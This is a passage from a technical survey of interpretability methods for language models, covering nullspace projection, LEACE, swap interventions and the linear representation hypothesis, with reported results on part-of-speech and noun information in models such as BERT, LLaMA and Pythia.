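Elazar and colleagues applied nullspace projection to BERT's last layer. In their first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to output, so the task was mostly copying and accuracy started at 94.12%. Removing information about 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy to 61.92%, compared with 89.65% after deleting the same number of random directions. Retraining with the tags supplied raised accuracy to 97.26%, so the drop passed both controls. This is higher than the original accuracy because retraining with the tags also helps when the vectors are intact.

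A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against a baseline of 59%, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property was removed, though six properties are too few to establish a general pattern.

The experiment closest to a noun test masked each word, so BERT had to predict it from context. Removing only the distinction between nouns and all other words lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 55.79%. Accuracy in the random controls fell to between 56.05% and 56.49%, so at most 0.7 points of the drop can be due to noun information, and perhaps less than 0.3. The same number of removal rounds aimed at determiners lowered accuracy by 5.94 points.

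Removing all 12 tags at once from the masked words had a much larger effect, but mostly on words other than nouns.

| Masked word | Original accuracy | Random directions deleted | All tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 42.91% | 38.94% | 34.26% |
| Verb | 46.72% | 44.85% | 34.99% |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 83.53% | 16.64% |
| Conjunction | 78.01% | 72.94% | 4.28% |

After the removal, BERT often put nouns and verbs where grammatical words belonged. Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it replaced 3,982 with a noun or verb, up from 200 before the removal. In the sentences the experimenters inspected, *and* became *rotate* and *of* became *say*.

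Nullspace projection had deleted 240 of BERT's 768 directions to achieve this. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments with methods that delete only one direction per tag. The table shows BERT's accuracy after they removed the 12 coarse tags. Before the removal, its accuracy was 94.12% with the word visible and 56.98% with it masked.

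| Method | Directions deleted | Visible, tags removed | Visible, random control | Masked, tags removed | Masked, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 33.29% | 54.29% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 48.56% | 56.87% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 50.44% | 56.74% |

All three methods reduced accuracy more than their random controls, so the finding that BERT uses part-of-speech information still holds. The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the method. With the word visible, accuracy fell by 21 points under nullspace projection and by 4 under LEACE. Restoring the tags brought accuracy back to between 96.5% and 96.9% in every case, so the second control did not help to choose between these figures. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed a finer set of 45 tags, nullspace projection failed the first control, because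 it left accuracy at 14.6% while random deletion lowered it to 4.9%.

BERT's accuracy on nouns was 53.85% before the coarse part-of-speech tags were removed. Removing them with nullspace projection lowered it by 16.24 points and with mean projection by 5.13, but removing them with LEACE raised it by 0.85. Taken literally, these results suggest that BERT needs no part-of-speech information to predict nouns and that earlier results reflected damage to other information.

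But the sample may have been tiny. These percentages fit a sample of 117 nouns, with 63 correct at the start and net changes of 19, 6 and 1 words. If a dozen answers changed at random, the number correct would typically rise or fall by three or four, so a gain of one word is no evidence either way and a loss of six is weak evidence. The published figures also come from a single run. The result for determiners is much clearer, since accuracy on them fell by 68 points with both mean projection and LEACE.

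### Removing part of speech at every layer

*LEACE* includes a more drastic test on models that read from left to right. The test erases part-of-speech information from the input to every transformer block, working upwards from the first because erasing something at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. For comparison, the paper also reports results for deleting a random subspace of the same size at every layer, and for SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

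The table gives the models' losses in bits per byte of text; lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring the context.

| Model | Unaltered | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
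| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Deleting linearly encoded part-of-speech information more than doubled LLaMA 7B's loss, while random deletion had no visible effect. The experimenters call this strong evidence that such models rely heavily on that information. Using SAL for the deletion would have made the reliance look even greater because, they say, it also damages other features.

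Pythia 6.9B's result suggests that LEACE also did some damage of this kind. After the erasure, the model did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make every other use of context worthless. The altered vectors more likely made later layers malfunction.

The random control is also weaker here than it looks, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random subspace of fewer than 20 dimensions typically contains less than half a percent of a vector's squared length. The directions that separate word classes probably contain much more. A fairer control would delete directions that carry as much of the variation but are unrelated to part of speech.

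### Why the noun result is so much smaller

Removing the noun distinction from BERT's last layer lowered its accuracy by about one point, while removing all part-of-speech tags from every layer of LLaMA more than doubled its loss. These experiments used different models, measures and removal methods, so part of the difference may be unrelated to nouns.

The number of tags removed clearly matters. In BERT's last layer, with masked words and the same removal method, removing every tag lowered performance by about 24 points, while removing only the noun distinction lowered it by about 1. Removing the noun distinction leaves most of the differences among the other classes in place. If BERT can still rule out verbs, determiners and adjectives for a masked word, it can favour nouns by elimination.

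Accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance on noun information. Knowing that a gap needs a noun leaves thousands of candidates, whereas English has so few determiners that *the* is a good guess when a gap needs one. BERT could lose some of its preference for nouns without getting many more words wrong, because it often predicted the wrong noun already. The total probability it assigns to nouns would be a more sensitive measure.

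Later layers may also restore what an experimenter removes from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers could presumably recompute a word's class from its identity and its neighbours. When the words were masked, removing the tags from the second layer left later probes at only 33–42% accuracy. In a repeat of the visible-word experiment using LEACE on one layer at a time, removing the tags from any layer before the eighth had little effect on BERT's predictions, and removing them from the eleventh had the largest effect.

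This explains why removing a property at every layer does more harm than removing it at one. It cannot explain BERT's noun result, because noun information was removed in the last layer, and only the output step comes after that. But by then BERT may already have used noun information to select a particular word. A last-layer vector that strongly favours *goat* no longer needs to encode separately that the word should be a noun.

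A more direct comparison would use LEACE to erase only the noun distinction at every layer and measure how much probability the model then gives to nouns. LEACE's developers called for tests on concepts narrower than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran such tests on a small transformer, though not for nouns. They trained it to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or logical formulas. During training, phrases such as *on the table* modified only direct objects. They then tested whether the model could handle such phrases after indirect objects, as in *gave the girl in the room a hat*, or after subjects.

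Kumon and Yanaka studied a part of the network that handled the new sentences much better than the whole network did. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced its accuracy on them to nearly zero. Erasing only the information about modified indirect objects reduced accuracy less, so the network must have had some other way to handle them. For modified subjects, the narrow erasure reduced accuracy almost as much as the broad one. Erasing information about modified direct objects improved the results, apparently because the network relied too heavily on a pattern in its training data.

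They also checked whether the erasure damaged other information by using a linear probe on the altered vectors to translate individual words, a task that needs no syntax. Erasing phrase boundaries lowered the share of sentences with every content word correct from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full network, and by 4 and 7 percentage points in the two smaller networks. An all-layer noun test could use a similar check, for example whether the altered vectors still distinguish *goat* from *bandwidth*.

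### Swapping instead of deleting

Every word either is or is not a noun in its sentence, so a model would not normally encounter a vector with no noun information. An alternative to deleting this information is to replace it with its opposite. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT, using the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They judged each method with separately trained probes. A completeness of 1 means the probes gave exactly the intended answer, which is the opposite number after a swap and an even split between singular and plural after a deletion. A second score measured how well the method preserved the number of another noun in the sentence.

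In the last layer, nullspace projection had a completeness score of 0.33 and a preservation score of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes each vector across their boundaries, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Without intervention, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but under most settings of AlterRep its accuracy fell close to zero. This is strong evidence that BERT's output step uses the subject's number.

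Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion scores low because the idea itself is flawed. English has no version of *boy* without grammatical number, so no natural example shows what a "neutral" vector should look like. No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep, a linear method, did best in the last three layers, and nonlinear swaps did best in the first nine, so a linear intervention that works in the last layer may not work in the middle layers.

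Swapping also lets researchers compare directions. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) collected 29 grammatical tasks made up of sentence pairs such as *The author near the senators*, which needs *is* next, and *The authors near the senators*, which needs *are*. They changed a hidden state's position along a chosen direction to match its counterpart's in the other sentence, as in the correction to *man* in *The old man the boats*. The table shows the average effects in Pythia 6.9B. Each effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds between the two continuations change, so an effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds by about 31.

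| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Linear discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹δ, the same direction that LEACE uses to read a property. This direction had hardly any effect on the model's output. That may be partly because Arora and colleagues had only 400 training pairs to estimate Σ, but the result also fits the six-word example, in which the best direction for reading nounhood was a poor one for changing it. Ordinary linear probes did better, and slightly better than the class averages. A probe can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but the probe's accuracy does not guarantee this.

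Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect because it trains the direction to produce the desired change in the output. For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced *is* and *are* with arbitrary words, *dog* and *give*, and trained the direction to produce those. This also worked, and the method's advantage disappeared once they subtracted the control's effect. (The second column can exceed the first because the effect on the arbitrary words is sometimes negative.) The method even found effective directions in a model that had not yet learnt anything. With enough freedom, a search can find a direction that controls the output even if the model doesn't normally use it.

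None of the 29 tasks contrasts nouns with other words. To test nouns, one could take the hidden states of *walk* in *they walk* and *the walk*, swap their components along the noun direction, and check whether *was* becomes more likely after *they walk* and less likely after *the walk*.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A successful swap may still mislead if it produces a vector unlike any that the model normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose noun vectors fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the noun at the right edge with the second coordinate of the noun at the top gives a vector √2 × r from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates came from real nouns. In language models, three common kinds of intervention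 all produced vectors that differed more from natural vectors than natural vectors differ from each other.

A difference between altered and natural vectors is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if their output depends only on whether a score is positive, it doesn't matter how far above zero the intervention pushes it. The difference causes problems when an altered vector activates parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. Grant and colleagues found that a training penalty could keep altered vectors closer to natural ones without lowering the intervention's success rate, although they present this as a first step.

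Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu knew which interventions relied on them. When distributed alignment search was trained on a gender task with one type of planted pathway present, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. The search still succeeded when Liu barred it from the directions the model used. Liu also developed a test that identifies many of these false successes, provided the pathway causes unusual activity in individual units.

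Because Liu put the pathways there, these results do not show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. The results still make a trained intervention weaker evidence than an intervention along a direction chosen in advance. For nouns, an experimenter could take the direction from a probe or from class averages, move each vector no further along it than real words differ, and check that the altered vectors resemble those of real nouns or verbs.

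### What a null result leaves open

Elazar and colleagues argue that if removing a property has little effect, the property isn't a significant factor in how the model solves the task. That conclusion may not hold for the noun direction. The model may use nonlinear information that a linear method doesn't remove, or a copy of the information at another word's position. It may have used the information before the layer where the experimenter intervened. The outcome measure may also be too coarse, or the sample too small, to detect a real effect.

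A null result is more convincing when the same procedure detects an effect elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues' masked-word experiment did detect one, since removing the determiner distinction clearly lowered accuracy. Their noun result therefore supports the narrow claim that BERT's output step gains less than about a point of accuracy from a linear distinction between nouns and everything else, but not the broader claim that BERT makes no use of the distinction. Hernandez and Andreas applied nullspace projection to the same layer but measured the probability of a noun instead of accuracy, and they found a larger effect.

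## Why properties might be linear, and what a failed linear probe shows

Linear probes, like linear removal tests, can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. If a linear probe for nouns scored no better than its baseline, we could conclude that the model does not represent nounhood only by assuming that models encode the properties they represent as linear directions.

Lee and colleagues describe two versions of this premise. The strong linear representation hypothesis is that all the features a neural network uses have linear directions, and the weak hypothesis is that some do. Only under the strong version does a failed probe support the conclusion that the model does not use the property. Even then, the vectors can still carry information about the property that the model ignores.

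One counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but the weak hypothesis is much harder to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not among the "some" features it covers. The weak hypothesis also predicts very little, since finding a direction for one feature in one model does not guarantee finding one for another feature or in another model. Even so, many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear methods. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers containing the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

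### The log-odds argument

The main theoretical argument for linearity concerns the last step of a language model. If h is the context vector for a text x and u_y is the output vector for a possible next word y, the model gives that word the probability

P(y | x) = exp(h·u_y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two words, a and b, Z(x) cancels:

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = h·u_a − h·u_b = h·(u_a − u_b)

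The difference u_a − u_b is the same for every text, so the log-odds between any two words are a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, which is what a linear probe computes. If h·u_a is 3.2 and h·u_b is 0.9, the log-odds are 2.3, so a is about ten times as probable as b.

It follows that a property is linearly available at the last layer if it changes the average log-odds between two possible next words. For example, a left-to-right model should give *is* a higher probability, relative to *the*, after *goat* than after *eat*. Suppose the log-odds of *is* over *the* average 2 after nouns and −1 after other words. Because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the context vector's coordinates, the average context vector at nouns must differ from the average at other words. By the class-means theorem, nounhood is then linearly available at the last layer.

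The guarantee is modest. The probe may do only slightly better than a constant guess, because many other things also affect the choice between *is* and *the*. The argument also would not cover a property that raises the odds in some texts and lowers them in others, leaving the average unchanged for every pair of words.

The argument does not apply to the middle layers, because the formula covers only vectors that go straight into the output step. A middle layer's hidden state first passes through more blocks, which contain nonlinear functions. For example, the hidden state could hold the two coordinates of an exclusive-or problem, and a later block could compute their product, which makes the answer linear.

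Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which linear probes and interventions for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at the 15th layer. The nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory applies. They treat this mismatch as an open problem. One clue is that Merullo and others found linear relations between things that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often.

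### Models with the same predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain linear properties hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. Otherwise, one model might have a linear noun direction while another made the same predictions without one. If two models always give the same next-token probabilities, an invertible linear transformation connects the parts of their context vectors that affect those probabilities. This transformation can change angles, but it preserves separating hyperplanes.

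Their version of linear probing uses the model's own answers as labels. The model receives a text followed by a question, such as whether the text is in English. It passes if a linear function of its vector for the text alone gives the probabilities it would assign to "yes" and "no" after the question. A noun version could ask whether the last word of the text is a noun.

The theorem requires the two models to have the same vocabulary and exactly the same predictions. It also requires the property to lie in the part of the space that affects predictions, because a model can distort the rest arbitrarily. Training on the same data would produce identical predictions only if both models could reproduce the data's distribution perfectly. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they can: a fixed number of coordinates limits what a model can express, and the exponential formula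 gives every text a nonzero probability, including texts that never occur.

The theorem could help explain why linear properties are so widespread, but not why they arise, since it would also hold if no model had them. Real models are also more regular than the theorem requires. For example, the step from *easy* to *easiest* is often parallel to the step from *lucky* to *luckiest* in the full vectors, whereas the theorem preserves parallel steps only in the part of the vectors that affects predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour the more regular models.

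### Linear readers

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to derive linearity from the architecture. The output step multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, and attention does the same to the information it copies between positions. They prove that any feature the model passes through such a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context.

However, their definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a weighted sum of the interface's outputs recover the feature's value. For nouns, the theorem therefore shows little more than that nounhood has a fixed direction if a fixed weighted sum recovers it. It doesn't explain why a fixed weighted sum would recover nounhood.

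The theorem also leaves out the nonlinear parts of a transformer. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes and depend on products of two vectors. It doesn't cover feedforward networks either, since a few neurons together can compute exclusive-or.

Their experiment shows that a linear probe can fail on information the model uses. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). This gap could not occur with the usual linear output step, because a probe could copy its weights. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.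 A nonlinear output network therefore allows linear structure but does not require it, and much of the processing applied to a transformer's middle layers is also nonlinear.

### Circles and onions

The best-known exception to the strong hypothesis is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension, and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

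A linear probe can identify each day of the week even if the days lie on a circle rather than along a single direction. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Along the direction from the centre to Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. But a linear probe in this plane could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a straight line divides a circle into two unbroken arcs.

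Engels and colleagues thought the circle reflected continuous time, with early morning lying slightly towards the previous day, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later found seven separate states in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving the vector up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large shifts along a time-of-day direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

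The circle may also come from the text itself. Prieto and colleagues found that the months form a circle in the main components of word co-occurrence data, before any network has processed the data. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

Position in a sequence is a clearer case of nonlinear encoding. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024) trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction. The number 372 similarly stores three digits at different scales, and no linear function of the number gives its middle digit. Csordás and colleagues compare this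 encoding to the layers of an onion, since any direction cuts through several layers at once. Networks with 128 units or more gave each position its own linear subspace, so a shortage of space may have caused the layered encoding. Large language models have more units, but they also have far more to store.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Sometimes an encoding looks nonlinear only because the experimenter chose the wrong labels, as happened with the Othello network mentioned earlier. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained this small transformer on lists of legal moves and never showed it the board. Nonlinear probes could still recover from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

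*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
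| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

The two sets of labels are related by exclusive-or. Let m be 1 for my piece and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the model encodes m and t along separate directions, and all four combinations are equally common, black and white pieces have the same average vector. A linear probe then cannot separate them, even though the model encodes both m and t, which together determine the colour.

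This would also explain why the linear probe's accuracy was only 75%. On average over a whole game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of the pieces would be right about three-quarters of the time.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the new labels suit the task better because the rules for a legal move depend only on which pieces are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions. They shifted the hidden states to change who owned a piece, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

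Nanda and colleagues warn that whether a representation is linear can depend on how we describe the world. If a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, the neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. In a model that computes gravity, squared distance might be the more natural feature.

The same mistake is possible with nouns. English adds *-s* to plural nouns (*goats*) and to singular present-tense verbs (*eats*), but usually not to singular nouns or plural verbs. Among these four groups, whether a word ends in *-s* is therefore an exclusive-or of its class and number. A model could encode class and number each along its own direction, and a linear probe for the ending could still fail. An experimenter who tested only the ending might wrongly conclude that the model had no linear representation of these words' grammar.

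### Nouns on all sides of the other words

A linear probe for nouns could also fail because of how the nouns are arranged. Suppose a model places animals at (3, 0), tools at (−3, 0), places at (0, 3) and ideas at (0, −3), with all other words at (0, 0). If the four groups are equally large, the average of the nouns is also (0, 0). By the class-means theorem, no linear probe can then get a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

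If 40% of the words are nouns, logistic regression will classify every word as "not a noun" and reach 60% accuracy. A line chosen for accuracy could reach 80%, the most any line can achieve, by separating two neighbouring groups of nouns, such as animals and places, from the rest. A nonlinear probe can classify every word correctly, because |x₁| + |x₂| is 3 for every noun and 0 for every other word. A probe with four hidden units can compute this sum, and so could a feedforward network in the model's next block. The model could therefore use nounhood even though the linear probe didn't detect it.

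Linear probes easily find real nouns in the models researchers have tested, so nouns are not arranged this way in those models. The log-odds argument also rules out the arrangement at the last layer of any model whose average log-odds differ after nouns. The arrangement remains possible in a middle layer or for some other property.

### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

When a linear probe fails, it is natural to try one with a hidden layer. If the second probe does much better on new words, the vectors contain information about the property that a weighted sum cannot extract. In the Othello model's best layers, the second kind of probe did better by more than 20 points. For part-of-speech tags in ELMo, the gap was a tenth of a point, which left almost no difference for a nonlinear encoding to explain.

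A large gap does not show that the model encodes the property nonlinearly. The labels may combine several linear features, as black and white did, or the larger probe may have memorised more. Holding out word types and running a control task help rule out memorisation. To check the labels, an experimenter can look for simpler properties that have linear directions and together determine the original one.

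If both probes fail, the case for absence is stronger, but only for those kinds of probe and that amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a vector that identifies its word almost always contains the information in some form. The model's behaviour provides a separate check. If a model continues *the walk* as a noun requires and *they walk* as a verb requires, and does the same for many other words, something in its hidden states must distinguish the two uses, even if both probes fail.

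### What remains after linear erasure

Erasure experiments show how much information linear methods can miss. The erasure method LEACE blocks only linear predictors, so a nonlinear classifier may still detect the property. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* by training neural networks with hidden layers on vectors before and after LEACE.

| Vectors | Property | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Guessing |
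|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Dialect | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Single words (GloVe) | Male or female association | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |

The first property is labeled "race" in the dataset, but the label records whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English. The tweets' vectors came from a network trained to classify sentiment. Removing one of their 300 dimensions with LEACE lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 points, but it made the dialect harder to extract, since the description length of the labels rose from 136 to 190 kilobits.

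Removing the nonlinear information required much larger changes. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method lowered the classifier's accuracy on dialect to 57.2% by keeping only 15 of the 300 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a tweet's sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

A small change to the six-word example shows how nounhood could survive linear erasure. Each word has the vector (n + f, f), and LEACE leaves (f, f). Suppose every noun is either very rare or very common, with f = −2 for half of them and f = 2 for the other half, and every other word has f = 0. After erasure, the nouns lie at (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and the other words at (0, 0). The two groups have the same average, as LEACE guarantees, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre can still identify every noun.

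If a model's predictions barely change after LEACE removes linear information about nounhood from a middle layer, an experimenter should train a nonlinear probe on the altered vectors to see whether they still contain noun information that later layers could recover.
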